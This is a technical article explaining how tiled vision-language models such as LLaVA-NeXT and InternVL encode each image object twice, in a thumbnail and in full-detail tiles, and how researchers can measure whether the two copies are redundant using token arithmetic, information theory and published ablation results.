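# Redundancy between thumbnail and tile tokens in vision-language models that tile their images

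## How tiling puts each object into the input twice

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. Most open models of this kind combine an image encoder and a large language model that were developed separately. The encoder often accepts images of only one fixed, fairly small size, and shrinking a large image to fit loses detail. The small print on a scanned page, for example, disappears at 336 by 336 pixels. Tiling is a common way to keep that detail. The software cuts the image into pieces that fit the encoder, called tiles, and encodes each at full detail. It also adds a shrunken version of the whole image, called the thumbnail, as an overview. Anything in the image therefore reaches the language model through both the thumbnail and the tiles.

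This duplication matters to researchers who want to know which part of the input an answer came from, because an object they erase from the tiles is still in the thumbnail. How much it matters depends partly on preprocessing details that papers often describe in only a sentence or two.

### From pixels to tokens

LLaVA, a family of open models that began in 2023, has the standard layout. Its encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP divides its input into square patches, 14 pixels on a side in the version that LLaVA-NeXT uses, and turns each patch into a vector. The vectors then pass through layers of attention, where each one takes in a weighted mixture of information from the others. Before they reach the language model, a small two-layer network called the projector converts each patch vector into a visual token, which has the same format as the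 model's own word vectors. An input of 336 by 336 pixels has 24 rows of 24 patches and so produces 576 visual tokens. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) lists this number per image for LLaVA-1.5, a predecessor of LLaVA-NeXT that uses a single view.

Attention inside the encoder means a visual token can hold information from outside its own 14-pixel patch. The token for a patch of sky beside a kite may carry some information about the kite. This mixing stops at the edges of each tile and the thumbnail, because the encoder processes each of them separately. The kite's copy in the tiles is, strictly, the set of tile tokens whose patches overlap the kite, though neighboring tokens may also hold some information about it.

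The language model receives the visual tokens in a single sequence, followed by the question. Its layers also use attention, but a causal mask restricts each position to drawing on itself and earlier positions. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel point out in *What's in the Image?* that the question and the generated words can therefore gather information from the image tokens, but the image tokens cannot gather information from them. The mask also applies among the visual tokens, so whichever view comes first cannot draw on the second. This is relevant to which copy the model uses to answer a spatial question.

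### AnyRes, step by step

Tiling works around the encoder's limited input resolution. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) explains that CLIP is not available in sizes above 336 by 336, and that adapting it to larger inputs usually requires further training on a large set of image-text pairs. The paper introduced LLaVA-1.5-HD, which splits the image into encoder-sized pieces, encodes them independently and joins the results. The model also receives a downsampled version of the whole image, which provides context and reduces the artifacts of splitting and rejoining. Adding this version raised scores on all three benchmarks in the paper's comparison.

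LLaVA-NeXT followed in January 2024. Its announcement (LLaVA, 2024) named the scheme AnyRes and listed seven grids: two by two, and horizontal or vertical strips of two, three or four tiles. The default configuration in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* omits the four-tile strips, leaving five grids. The arithmetic below uses those five.

LLaVA's preprocessing code (*mm utils* on Hugging Face is a user-uploaded copy) begins by picking a canvas. For each candidate, it finds the largest scale at which the whole image fits, counts the image pixels at that scale, and caps the count at the number of pixels in the original, since enlargement adds no detail. It picks the canvas with the highest count and breaks ties by choosing the one with the least leftover area. *HERO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler rule, which is to pick the canvas with the closest aspect ratio. The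 two rules can disagree. A photograph of 1,000 by 600 pixels is closer in shape to 2:1 than to 1:1, but the code picks the square canvas because the image would keep 672 by 403 pixels there, compared with 560 by 336 on the two-tile canvas.

Next the code resizes the image, keeping its proportions, and centres it on a black canvas of the chosen size. This leaves black bands above and below the photograph. The code then cuts the canvas into 336-pixel tiles, row by row from the top left. To make the thumbnail, it resizes the original directly to a 336-pixel square, without padding it or keeping its proportions. LLaVA-1.5-HD padded its overview first. The code puts the thumbnail before the tiles in the list.

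The encoder and projector process each piece separately, producing 576 visual tokens per piece. A later post from LLaVA gives the total for a grid of *a* by *b* tiles as (*a* × *b* + 1) × *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens per piece, so a two-by-two grid produces 5 × 576 = 2,880 tokens.

The tile tokens change order before the language model receives them. The merging code in vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, sets the thumbnail's 576 tokens aside and arranges the tile tokens as one large map of the picture. The map's first row is the first row of the top-left tile followed by the first row of the top-right tile. The code trims the rows or columns that cover padding, appends a learned "newline" token to each remaining row, and puts the thumbnail's tokens before the map. The thumbnail's rows get no newlines. Liu's version, in *llava_arch.py*, produces the same order.

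For the 1,000 by 600 photograph, trimming removes 20 of the 48 map rows. The remaining 28 rows of 48 tokens, 28 newlines and the thumbnail add up to 1,948 tokens. Because trimming removes whole patches, about nine original pixels along the top edge and nine along the bottom also lose their tile tokens, and only the thumbnail still covers them. Token counts in the literature often leave out the trimming. *Hierarchical and Query-Aware Visual Token Pruning for High-Resolution LVLMs* (Wei, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines its pruning budgets relative to 2,880 positions, including padding. A uniform budget of 25 percent is then 720 tokens, which for this photograph is 37.5 percent of the 1,920 tokens that show any part of the image.

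### One object, two sets of tokens

An image of exactly 672 by 672 pixels fills the two-by-two canvas without resizing or padding. It becomes four tiles and a thumbnail, which take 2,880 tokens, plus 48 newlines, for a total of 2,928. Suppose the image contains a square object 84 pixels on a side, with its top-left corner at x = 420, y = 84. The object ends at x = 504 and y = 168, so it lies wholly inside the top-right tile, which begins at x = 336. Each token covers 14 by 14 pixels, so the object fills a block of 6 by 6 tokens in that tile. The thumbnail halves every length, so the object fills a block of 3 by 3 tokens there.

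| View | Object's pixels within the piece | Columns and rows (from 0) | Tokens | Positions in the line of visual tokens (from 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail | x 210–252, y 42–84 | columns 15–17, rows 3–5 | 9 | 87–89, 111–113, 135–137 |
| Top-right tile | x 84–168, y 84–168 | columns 6–11, rows 6–11 | 36 | 900–905, 949–954, 998–1003, 1047–1052, 1096–1101, 1145–1150 |

The tile copy has four times as many tokens as the thumbnail copy and begins more than 750 positions after the thumbnail copy ends. It is also split into six short runs, with 43 other tokens between consecutive runs, because each map row is 49 positions long, including its newline.

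These figures are simple because the object's edges fall on patch borders in both views. If the object were five pixels further right and five further down, it would touch 49 tokens in the tile (7 by 7) and 16 in the thumbnail (4 by 4).

Two formulas give the positions of both copies in an image of any shape. A point (x, y) in an original of width W and height H falls in thumbnail column ⌊24x/W⌋ and row ⌊24y/H⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. In the tile map, before trimming, its column is ⌊(sx + p)/14⌋, where s is the scale of the resize and p is the padding on the left. The row is calculated the same way from y and the padding on top. The tiles keep the image's proportions but the thumbnail doesn't, so the two copies have the same shape only when the image is square. A 100-pixel square in the 1,000 by 600 photograph measures 67 by 67 pixels in the tiles but is 34 pixels wide and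 56 tall in the thumbnail. Its tile copy therefore covers 2.4 times the area of its thumbnail copy, rather than four times. Li and colleagues raise this misalignment as a weakness of methods that use the thumbnail's attention map to judge which tiles matter.

None of the five canvases is a single tile, so a small image of 336 by 336 pixels ties on all of them and is placed on a canvas one tile wide and two high. The code centres it there, so the border between the two tiles runs through its middle. After trimming, the tile map has 24 by 24 tokens, like the thumbnail. Every 14-pixel patch is therefore in the input twice with identical pixels, and the two versions differ only in what surrounded the patch when the encoder processed it. This follows from the code, not from any measurement. Such images would be a convenient control in an experiment on the two copies.

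In large images too, an object can straddle two tiles, and the encoder then processes each part separately. LLaVA-NeXT's reordering later puts the parts side by side in the feature map, but it doesn't change how they were encoded. The thumbnail is therefore the only view in which the encoder processes the whole object.

Later versions of AnyRes change the ratio of tile tokens to thumbnail tokens again. The LLaVA post extends the grids to six by six and caps the total number of tokens. When an image would exceed the cap, interpolation reduces the number of tokens per piece until the total fits. In Liu's code, this reduction applies only to the tile map, and the thumbnail keeps its full size. If the encoder gives 27 by 27 tokens per piece and the cap is nine tiles' worth, a six-by-six grid shrinks from 162 by 162 tile tokens to 81 by 81. An object then has about nine tile tokens for each thumbnail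 token instead of 36. This ratio can therefore differ a good deal between two models that both use AnyRes.

### InternVL's dynamic tiling

InternVL, a family of open models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses a similar design with larger tiles. *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (2024), the paper on InternVL 1.5, describes tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, up to 12 in training and up to 40 in testing. The encoder turns each tile into 32 by 32 vectors, and a regrouping step packs each two-by-two block of vectors into one token. This leaves 256 tokens per tile, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) gives the same number of tokens per tile for InternVL 2.5. InternVL3 keeps the scheme and, according to *ERASE* (2026), selects a grid by the image's aspect ratio and adds a thumbnail. For InternVL3.5 and an image of 896 by 896 pixels, *VTCBench*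 (2025) counts four tiles and a thumbnail, or 5 × 256 = 1,280 tokens.

The preprocessing function released with the InternVL models settles the remaining details, several of which differ from LLaVA-NeXT. It stretches the image to fit the grid without padding. It appends a thumbnail after the tiles, but only when the grid has more than one tile, so a one-tile image has no second copy. The model then concatenates the 256 tokens from each piece in that order, without rearranging them into rows that span the whole image and without adding newline tokens. These details come from the released code, not from the papers above. The Transformers library has a separate implementation, so an experimenter who addresses tokens by position should print the order for the checkpoint being used.

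When the 672-pixel picture from the earlier example is enlarged to 896 by 896, the object becomes 112 pixels wide, with its top-left corner at x = 560, y = 112. In the top-right tile it fills columns 4 to 7 and rows 4 to 7, which is 16 tokens. In the thumbnail it fills columns 10 and 11 and rows 2 and 3, which is 4 tokens. Counting from zero, the tile copy occupies four runs between positions 324 and 375, and the thumbnail copy comes later, at 1066–1067 and 1082–1083. The ratio is still four to one, but the order is reversed, so the causal mask now lets the thumbnail's tokens attend to the tiles' tokens instead of the other way around.

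Because the grid depends mainly on an image's shape, small images also get many tiles. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) fed resized benchmark images to 26 models and counted the resulting visual tokens. On V* Bench, a test of finding tiny details in crowded scenes, they varied the longer edge from 224 to 2,048 pixels. The largest token count for the InternVL models was only about 1.067 times the smallest, so a 224-pixel input gets nearly as many tiles as a 2,048-pixel one, and its tiles hold enlarged pixels with no more detail than the thumbnail. The two views of such an input differ in token count and framing but show almost the same content.

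### Which models duplicate the image

Tiling is one of several ways to handle high-resolution images. Wei and colleagues sort high-resolution models into three groups. The crop-based group, which includes LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL, Monkey and LLaVA-UHD, combines local pieces of the image with a thumbnail. Native-resolution models such as Qwen2-VL and Pixtral process the image at its own size and shape, so they produce one set of tokens and no second copy. The dual-encoder group, which includes Mini-Gemini and LLaVA-HR, adds an auxiliary high-resolution stream to a low-resolution one, which is a different kind of doubling from using a thumbnail and tiles.

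Among the open model series of 2025, InternVL3 and InternVL3.5 still tile with a thumbnail, while Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL do not. Zhao and colleagues list both Qwen models under dynamic resolution, meaning that the token count grows with the image. The first LLaVA-UHD is in the crop-based group, but *LLaVA-UHD v3* (2025) encodes the whole image at native resolution and notes that slicing tends to fragment objects. Among closed models, *VTCBench* classes GPT-5 as thumbnail-based because OpenAI counts 140 tokens for each 512-pixel tile plus a base of 70, though token accounting is weak evidence about the architecture.

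Neither of the two surveys from October 2026 covers a model released that year. The newest series in Zhao and colleagues' sample date from 2025, and Wei and colleagues ran their experiments on LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Whether a newer model adds a thumbnail can be checked in its preprocessing code, but this takes some care. Llama 4's preprocessing, as MaxText implements it, selects a canvas from a list of resolutions, and Hugging Face's image processor file for MiniMax-VL-01 contains the same selection function as LLaVA's. Such a function determines only how the image is cut, and a separate line of code determines whether a thumbnail is added to the tiles.

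A model's name is not enough to determine whether an experiment involved two copies. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* tested InternVL3.5-14B with tiling switched off because the test images were small, so its results describe a single-view model, regardless of the default setting. In contrast, Kaduri and colleagues report an average of about 1,600 visual tokens per image for InternVL2, or roughly five tiles and a thumbnail.

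### Attribution, ablation and attention knockout

Attribution is one of three main ways researchers try to identify which part of an input produced an answer. It gives each part a score for how much it contributed to the output. Some methods compute the score from gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in that part, and others use attention weights. In a tiled model, an object gets two sets of scores, one for its copy in the thumbnail and one for its copy in the tiles.

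Ablation means removing or overwriting something and comparing the output before and after. The experimenter can ablate one copy of an object or both at once (joint ablation). Deleting tokens shifts the position of every token after them, while overwriting them keeps the positions but may give the model vectors unlike any from its training. Liu's LLaVA-NeXT code has a setting, "nobase", that leaves the thumbnail out of the input.

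Attention knockout keeps every token in place but stops chosen positions from attending to others at chosen layers. Kaduri and colleagues used it on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2-76B to cut the image tokens off from the question, the generated words, or both. They blocked all the image tokens as one group, so in InternVL2 the thumbnail and tiles were blocked together. The same technique can block only the thumbnail or only the tiles if the experimenter knows which positions belong to each.

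## What it means for the two copies to be redundant

The two copies of an object can be redundant in at least three senses. They can carry the same information, their vectors can be similar, or the model can be able to answer from either one alone, in which case the copies are substitutable. Each sense needs a different test, and a result about one often doesn't establish whether the others hold.

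### Three senses of redundancy

The thumbnail and tile copies of an object carry the same information about the correct answer to a question if neither adds anything about the answer once the other is available. In symbols, I(Y; L | G) = I(Y; G | L) = 0, where G (for global) is the thumbnail copy, L (for local) is the tile copy, Y is the correct answer, I stands for information, and the bar means "given". Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call this functional similarity. They define representational similarity in the same way, but with the whole input image in place of Y. They prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every question whose answer the image determines. Functional similarity on one question does not guarantee representational similarity, because two representations can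 agree on everything that question needs and differ on the rest.

The geometric similarity of two vectors is only loosely related to their use. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image classifiers. For each pair they trained a "stitcher", a small linear map that converts one network's internal vectors into the other's format, and measured how much accuracy remained. More than 95 percent of the accuracy nearly always remained when the vectors matched closely, but this was often true when they matched poorly too. Stitching also often worked well in only one direction. None of the networks was a transformer, so applying these results to visual tokens is an extrapolation, but they suggest that a low similarity score between thumbnail and tile tokens would be weak evidence that the copies differ in use.

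A finished vision-language model has no stitcher and must answer with the weights it already has. If a model learned in training to take colours only from the tile positions, the thumbnail copy could hold the same colour information and still be useless as a replacement. Whether one copy can substitute for the other therefore depends on the particular model as well as on the copies.

### Splitting the information into four parts

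Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that two sources give about a target into four parts, a method known as partial information decomposition. For the two copies it reads:

I(Y; G, L) = R + U_G + U_L + S

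R is redundant information, which either copy gives alone. U_G and U_L are unique to the thumbnail copy and the tile copy. S is synergy, which only the two together give. A one-bit example of each kind makes the terms concrete:

- A large dog is black or white with equal probability, and both views show its colour. Then R = 1 and the other terms are zero.
- A small printed digit is 3 or 8, and only the tiles show it clearly enough to tell. Then U_L = 1.
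- An experimenter colours a square red or blue in the thumbnail, and independently red or blue in the tiles, then asks whether the colours match. Each view alone leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, so S = 1.

The synergy example needs an artificial input, since the two views of an ordinary photograph never disagree about a colour in this way.

The parts add up to ordinary mutual information terms: I(Y; G) = R + U_G, I(Y; L) = R + U_L, and I(Y; G | L) = U_G + S. The total and the two single-copy amounts give only three equations for four unknowns, so the method also needs a definition of R. Williams and Beer take, for each possible answer, the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about it, and average over the answers. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) notes a lack of agreement on how to measure redundancy and criticises this choice. One might object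 that the rule can give a positive R even when the views have nothing in common. Suppose the answer is a pair of independent fair coin flips, one visible only in the thumbnail and the other only in the tiles. Each view gives one bit about every possible pair, so the rule yields R = 1.

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) applied the decomposition to LLaVA in *How Vision Becomes Language*, but their two sources of information about the answer were the image tokens and the question tokens. At each of 32 layers, they averaged the image tokens into one vector and the question tokens into another. They compressed these vectors, transformed them to be roughly Gaussian, and calculated the four terms. Vision-unique information was highest in the first layers and then declined. By the last layer, language-unique information averaged about 82 percent of the total in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 81 percent in LLaVA-1.6-7B,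 the LLaVA-NeXT model. They then blocked attention between the image and the question in LLaVA-1.6-7B. On questions about relations between objects, vision-unique information rose by 18 percent and synergy by 26 percent. They take this as a sign that visual evidence normally moves into the question's positions.

The trend across layers is more reliable than the amounts. Wu and colleagues warn against taking the bit values literally. Their abstract reports synergy below 2 percent, but synergy averages 1.28 of 22.28 bits in their final-layer results, or nearly 6 percent. Under their formula for redundancy, one of the two unique terms should be zero, but both are above zero in most of the reported rows.

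The study also does not compare the thumbnail with the tiles. For LLaVA-1.6, it averages the tokens from both views together, and with a full two-by-two grid, four-fifths of those tokens come from the tiles. A version that compared the two copies would average each copy's tokens separately. The result would be easiest to interpret at the language model's input, because in later layers the tile positions can draw on the thumbnail. Attention could then increase R simply by moving information from the thumbnail to the tiles.

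### Why a computable thumbnail can still help

The thumbnail and tiles of an ordinary image come from the same picture, so stitching the tiles together and shrinking the result gives nearly the same thumbnail. If G were exactly computable from L, then I(Y; G | L) would be zero, and so would U_G + S. Neither term can be negative, so both would be zero however R is defined. The thumbnail would then add no information about Y beyond what the tiles provide.

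The exceptions at the pixel level are small. In LLaVA-NeXT, for instance, trimming can remove the tile tokens for a thin strip along the image's edge. The encoder may also discard some detail from the tiles, so the argument is weaker for tokens than for pixels, but it still suggests that the thumbnail should hardly matter.

In *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning*, Jacquin de Margerie, Roger and Rish (2025) trained tiled models with and without a thumbnail, and the thumbnail improved the score in 11 of 12 comparisons. *Beyond LLaVA-HD* (2024) also reports that local features alone are insufficient across its benchmarks.

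A more useful test of redundancy is what a reader with limited computing power can get from the tokens. Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could get. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message whose key anyone could find with enough computation. In Shannon's sense, the encrypted text is as informative as the plain text. But it is nearly useless to a reader with limited computing power, so decrypting it creates usable information.

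Their definition starts from a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach when it predicts Y from X, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Usable information is the improvement over predicting with no input:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Almudévar and Ortega define conditional V-information, which for the two copies is I_V(G → Y | L) = H_V(Y | L) − H_V(Y | G, L). It measures how much the thumbnail copy G adds about Y for a reader that already has the tile copy L. It can be large even when the Shannon conditional mutual information is zero. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes more generally that a feature computed from the input adds no new information but can make existing information more usable.

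Suppose a bar crosses the border between two tiles. Each half slopes up or down independently of the other, and the task is to tell whether the bar is straight or bent. The tiles contain enough information to do this, because the bar is straight exactly when the slopes match. But a reader that can only multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and turn the sum into a probability can do no better than guess from the two slopes, so H_V(Y | L) is one bit. The encoder processes the thumbnail's bar in one piece, and one of its output vectors might contain a feature for "straight". If it does, the same reader can answer perfectly, and the thumbnail adds one bit of usable information.

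A language model is a far stronger reader and might well infer the match from the slopes. How much a real thumbnail adds therefore has to be measured, and the result depends on V. If researchers train a new model without thumbnails, V is roughly the set of models that training can reach. If they delete the thumbnail from a finished model, V contains only that model. Xu and colleagues require that a reader be able to ignore its input, which guarantees that extra input never hurts. A finished model may not meet that requirement, so extra input can lower its performance. When Li and colleagues gave a model the thumbnail plus the tile they ranked least relevant, its score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, fell from 54.1 to 53.0.

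### Three ways a model can use two copies

The third sense of redundancy concerns behaviour, and simple formulas can describe it. Let g be 1 if the thumbnail copy is present and 0 if it is missing, and let l do the same for the tile copy. Rescale the model's score on the question so that it is 0 with neither copy and 1 with both. This subtracts whatever the model can guess from the wording or the rest of the scene. Three relations are then of special interest:

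| Copies present | Either suffices: g + l − gl | Each adds half: (g + l)/2 | Both needed: gl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thumbnail only | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tiles only | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts connections between a language model's components into OR, ADDER and AND gates. These correspond to the three columns, except that an ADDER's contributions need not be equal. The paper found that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths for different functions that are all necessary. The inputs to these gates are components such as attention heads, not parts of an image.

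Real cases can fall between the table's columns. If scores are scaled to be 0 with neither copy and 1 with both, any pattern of scores can be written as ag + bl + cgl, where g and l are 1 if the thumbnail and tile copies, respectively, are present and 0 if they are absent. Here a is the score with only the thumbnail copy, b is the score with only the tile copy, and c = 1 − a − b. The value of c is −1 if either copy suffices, 0 if the contributions add, and 1 if the model needs both. A question that the model answers entirely from the tiles has a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0.

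Averaging over images can hide whether the copies are redundant. Suppose either copy suffices for half the images in a test, and the model needs both for the other half. The average score with one copy missing is then 1/2, the same as if each copy contributed half the score on every image. An experimenter should therefore calculate c for each image before averaging. For a single image, a graded score such as the probability of the correct answer works better than a right-or-wrong score.

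The decomposition describes what the copies contain, while the formulas describe what a model does with them, so R need not correspond to "either suffices", or S to "both needed". The dog's colour has R = 1 whatever the model does, but a model trained only on inputs with both copies might still fail whenever either one is missing. Its behaviour would then look like gl.

### Four hard cases

The cases below use a 672 by 672 pixel image in LLaVA-NeXT, so the tiles keep its full detail and the thumbnail shrinks it to half its width and height. Results without a named source are predictions from the definitions.

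A dog 280 pixels wide and tall, inside one tile and aligned with the patches, covers 400 tile tokens and 100 thumbnail tokens. Either copy should be enough to tell that it is a dog, but the name on its collar tag may be legible only in the tile. Whether the two copies are redundant therefore depends on the question. An object more than 336 pixels wide cannot fit in one tile, so it is always split between tiles.

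A number 14 pixels high is one patch high in the tiles and half a patch high in the thumbnail. Models can read some text that fits within a single patch, so the thumbnail copy needs testing before anyone calls it illegible and counts the number as information unique to the tiles. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) shrank objects and text to fit within a single patch and found that models could still read short strings, even the four-letter word "Jack". In a 14-pixel patch, that leaves at most 3.5 pixels of width per letter. Their test had only 70 images, each with one item on a plain background, so it doesn't show that a model could read a 7-pixel number on a cluttered page.

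The height must also be measured in the tiles, not in the original file. In an original of 2,016 by 2,016 pixels, a number 14 pixels tall shrinks to under 5 pixels in the tiles and just over 2 in the thumbnail, so it is probably unreadable in both.

When a tile border cuts through an object, the tiles still contain all of its pixels, but the encoder processes each part separately. *HiRes-LLaVA* (2024) tests the effect of this by placing items at nine positions on a blank image that splits exactly into four tiles. Five of the positions lie on tile borders. LLaVA-NeXT's average score for identifying, locating and counting the items was 0.582 at the border positions and 0.662 at the others. The model also had the thumbnail, so an intact copy of the item there did not eliminate the difference.

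Some of the gap may come from location, because the border positions are at the centre and the middles of the sides, while the others are near the corners. A model from the same paper that shares information between tiles inside the encoder had a smaller gap, 0.620 against 0.665. This suggests that cutting the image into tiles causes part of the gap, though the two models also differ in their training.

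The size of the object should matter too. The thumbnail shows a large object whole, which is easier to use than two halves in separate tiles. A small object may be too coarse in the thumbnail and too fragmented in the tiles. In an example from *HiRes-LLaVA*, the tiled model Monkey misread the number 1.14, which was split between two tiles, as 1.4. A model might need both copies here, the tiles for the fine strokes and the thumbnail for how the halves join.

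When a model has to count four birds scattered over the picture, each bird has its own two copies, so one g and one l are no longer enough. Two models could both count correctly with either whole view missing and still work differently. One might combine evidence bird by bird, counting a bird if either of its copies is present. The other might count within a single view and use the other view only as a backup. To tell them apart, an experimenter could erase two birds from the thumbnail and the other two from the tiles. The first model would still answer four, while the second would answer two.

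### Repetition within one view

Tokens also repeat each other within a single view. Neighbouring patches of plain sky look alike, and attention in the encoder spreads information among them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has only one view, Fan and colleagues found that about 30 percent of the visual tokens were nearly identical to each other and hardly changed from one image to the next. Removing these tokens, which they call dead, raised the average score over 12 benchmarks from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1.

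Dead tokens are redundant in that they are dispensable. Their vectors are almost the same, but they share no information about the picture, so R is zero for any question about its content. The two copies of a dog, by contrast, may have quite different vectors that both contain information about the dog. Fan and colleagues did not find the repetitive pattern in InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL or Qwen3-VL. They did not test LLaVA-NeXT, but it has the same kind of CLIP encoder as LLaVA-1.5, so dead tokens may well appear in its thumbnail and in every tile.

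Repetition within a view makes experiments on tiled models harder to interpret. If a model keeps its accuracy after losing half of its tile tokens, the thumbnail may have supplied the missing information, or the remaining tile tokens may have been enough. Removing the thumbnail and then comparing accuracy with all the tile tokens and with half of them would help to separate these explanations. If accuracy still doesn't drop, the tiles had more tokens than the model needed.

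## How well each view works without the other

The closest published tests of whether one copy can replace the other remove a whole view or a whole tile rather than one object's copy. Most used LLaVA-NeXT-7B. They report benchmark scores, which show how often one view is enough but not for which objects.

### The thumbnail alone, and with one tile

*HERO* (Li et al.) ran LLaVA-NeXT-7B on the thumbnail alone, then on the thumbnail plus one tile. It ranked the tiles in two ways using CLIP, which can summarise an image or a text in a single vector. One ranking compared each tile with the question, and the other compared it with the thumbnail. The four benchmarks were POPE, which asks whether a named object is in the picture; TextVQA; MME, a set of yes-or-no questions on perception and reasoning; and RWQA, which asks about real-world scenes.

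| Input | MME | POPE | TextVQA | RWQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail only | 1490.9 | 84.7 | 54.1 | 51.7 |
| Thumbnail + tile that best matches the question | 1523.1 | 87.1 | 57.1 | 55.0 |
| Thumbnail + tile that least matches the question | 1477.9 | 85.2 | 53.0 | 52.6 |
| Thumbnail + tile most like the thumbnail | 1529.2 | 86.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 |
| Thumbnail + tile least like the thumbnail | 1467.7 | 85.7 | 54.0 | 52.4 |
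| Thumbnail + all tiles | 1519.0 | 87.6 | 64.8 | – |

The last row comes from the paper's main comparison, which leaves out RWQA. Relative to that row, the thumbnail alone keeps 98 percent of the score on MME, 97 percent on POPE and 83 percent on TextVQA. *Global Compression Commander* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classes both MME and TextVQA as high-resolution benchmarks, so image size doesn't explain the difference between them. The content of the questions seems to matter more.

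These percentages overstate how well the thumbnail works alone, because a model can get about half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right by guessing. If guessing scores 50 on POPE, the thumbnail alone keeps 34.7 of the 37.6 points above that, or 92 percent. A proper correction would need the model's score with neither view, which the paper doesn't give.

Full-input scores for this model also differ between papers. On POPE, Li and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both report 87.6, while Liu and colleagues report 86.5. On TextVQA, they report 64.8, 61.4 and 64.9 respectively. Depending on the baseline, the thumbnail alone therefore scores 1.8 to 2.9 points lower on POPE and 7.3 to 10.8 points lower on TextVQA. Differences in the prompt may explain the TextVQA spread. In *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that some set-ups include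 the image's text in the prompt, which makes the model less dependent on its visual tokens. If the thumbnail-only run did this, its score of 54.1 overstates how much the model can read from a thumbnail.

Adding the tile that best matches the question brings POPE to within half a point of the full input and MME slightly above it. On TextVQA, it recovers only 3.0 of the missing 10.7 points. A single tile covers only part of the picture, and CLIP may be poor at matching a question to the tile that contains the relevant text.

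The cleanest comparison in the table is between the tiles that match the question best and worst. Both inputs contain the whole thumbnail and one tile, so they have about the same length and layout and differ only in which region the model gets in full detail. The choice of tile changes the score by 4.1 points on TextVQA, 2.4 on RWQA and 1.9 on POPE. It would hardly matter if the thumbnail copy of the relevant region were as good as the tile copy.

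### The tiles alone

Liu and colleagues also ran LLaVA-NeXT-7B on each view separately. The thumbnail alone did better than the tiles alone on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of 20 abilities. The tiles did better on TextVQA and POPE. Liu and colleagues conclude that the views are complementary because the thumbnail shows the overall scene and the tiles show the details.

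The ScienceQA result is weak evidence for this because the benchmark's questions depend little on the image. In the same paper, the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model scored 67.9 on ScienceQA with all its visual tokens and 67.1 with a tenth of them. The MMBench result is more informative, and a second model partly supports it.

In *InternLM-XComposer2-4KHD*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the model of that name with and without its thumbnail, in a version with up to nine tiles. Without the thumbnail, the score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, fell from 79.5 to 75.1. On a subset of SEED-Bench, another general test, it fell from 76.6 to 76.2, a difference of roughly eight questions out of about 2,000. Scores also fell on the other five benchmarks, which include tests of reading documents, charts and text in photographs. The tiles did not fully replace the thumbnail on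 any of the seven benchmarks, even though their pixels contain almost all the information in the thumbnail.

The interpretation of the 4.4-point drop depends on whether Dong and colleagues retrained the model without a thumbnail, but they say only that they removed the view. Retraining is plausible because the neighbouring ablations in the paper, on newline tokens and on how the model merges tokens, change parts that normally require new training. If they did retrain the model, the result would agree with that of Jacquin de Margerie and colleagues, who trained models both ways and found that the thumbnail usually helped. If Dong and colleagues instead removed the thumbnail from a finished model, some of the drop could come from giving it an unfamiliar kind of input.

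Liu and colleagues also tested removing a single tile in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. They scored each tile by how strongly CLIP's summary vector attends to the matching region of the thumbnail, then compared dropping the highest-scoring tile with dropping the lowest-scoring one. Dropping the highest-scoring tile was worse by 2.4 percent on average, by 5.2 percent on TextVQA and by 5.5 percent on MM-Vet, a test of questions that combine several skills.

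These figures are the difference between two reduced inputs, so they don't measure the total effect of losing a tile. If the thumbnail stayed in the input, they show that the thumbnail copies did not fully make up for the missing tile. The effect is small, though. MM-Vet has only 218 questions, so a gap of 5.5 percent amounts to a dozen of them at most.

### Length, format and averages

Removing a view also shortens the input. For a two-by-two grid, the thumbnail alone has 576 visual tokens instead of 2,880. A shorter input can raise scores by itself. When Li and colleagues used *HERO* to keep 40 percent of the tokens, LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored higher than it did with the full input on six of ten benchmarks, including POPE, where its score rose from 87.6 to 88.9. The shorter input may also have raised the thumbnail-only scores, in which case losing the tiles' content lowers scores by more than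 the table suggests.

At a 20 percent budget, *HERO* keeps 576 tokens from an image with four tiles, about 115 from the thumbnail and 461 from the tiles. The model scored 61.9 on TextVQA and 88.4 on POPE with this mixture, compared with 54.1 and 84.7 with the thumbnail alone, which also has 576 tokens. Input length therefore can't explain why the thumbnail alone does badly on TextVQA.

The comparison favours the mixture in that *HERO* uses the question to decide how many tokens each tile gets, but images with two or three tiles get fewer than 576 tokens, which puts the mixture at a disadvantage.

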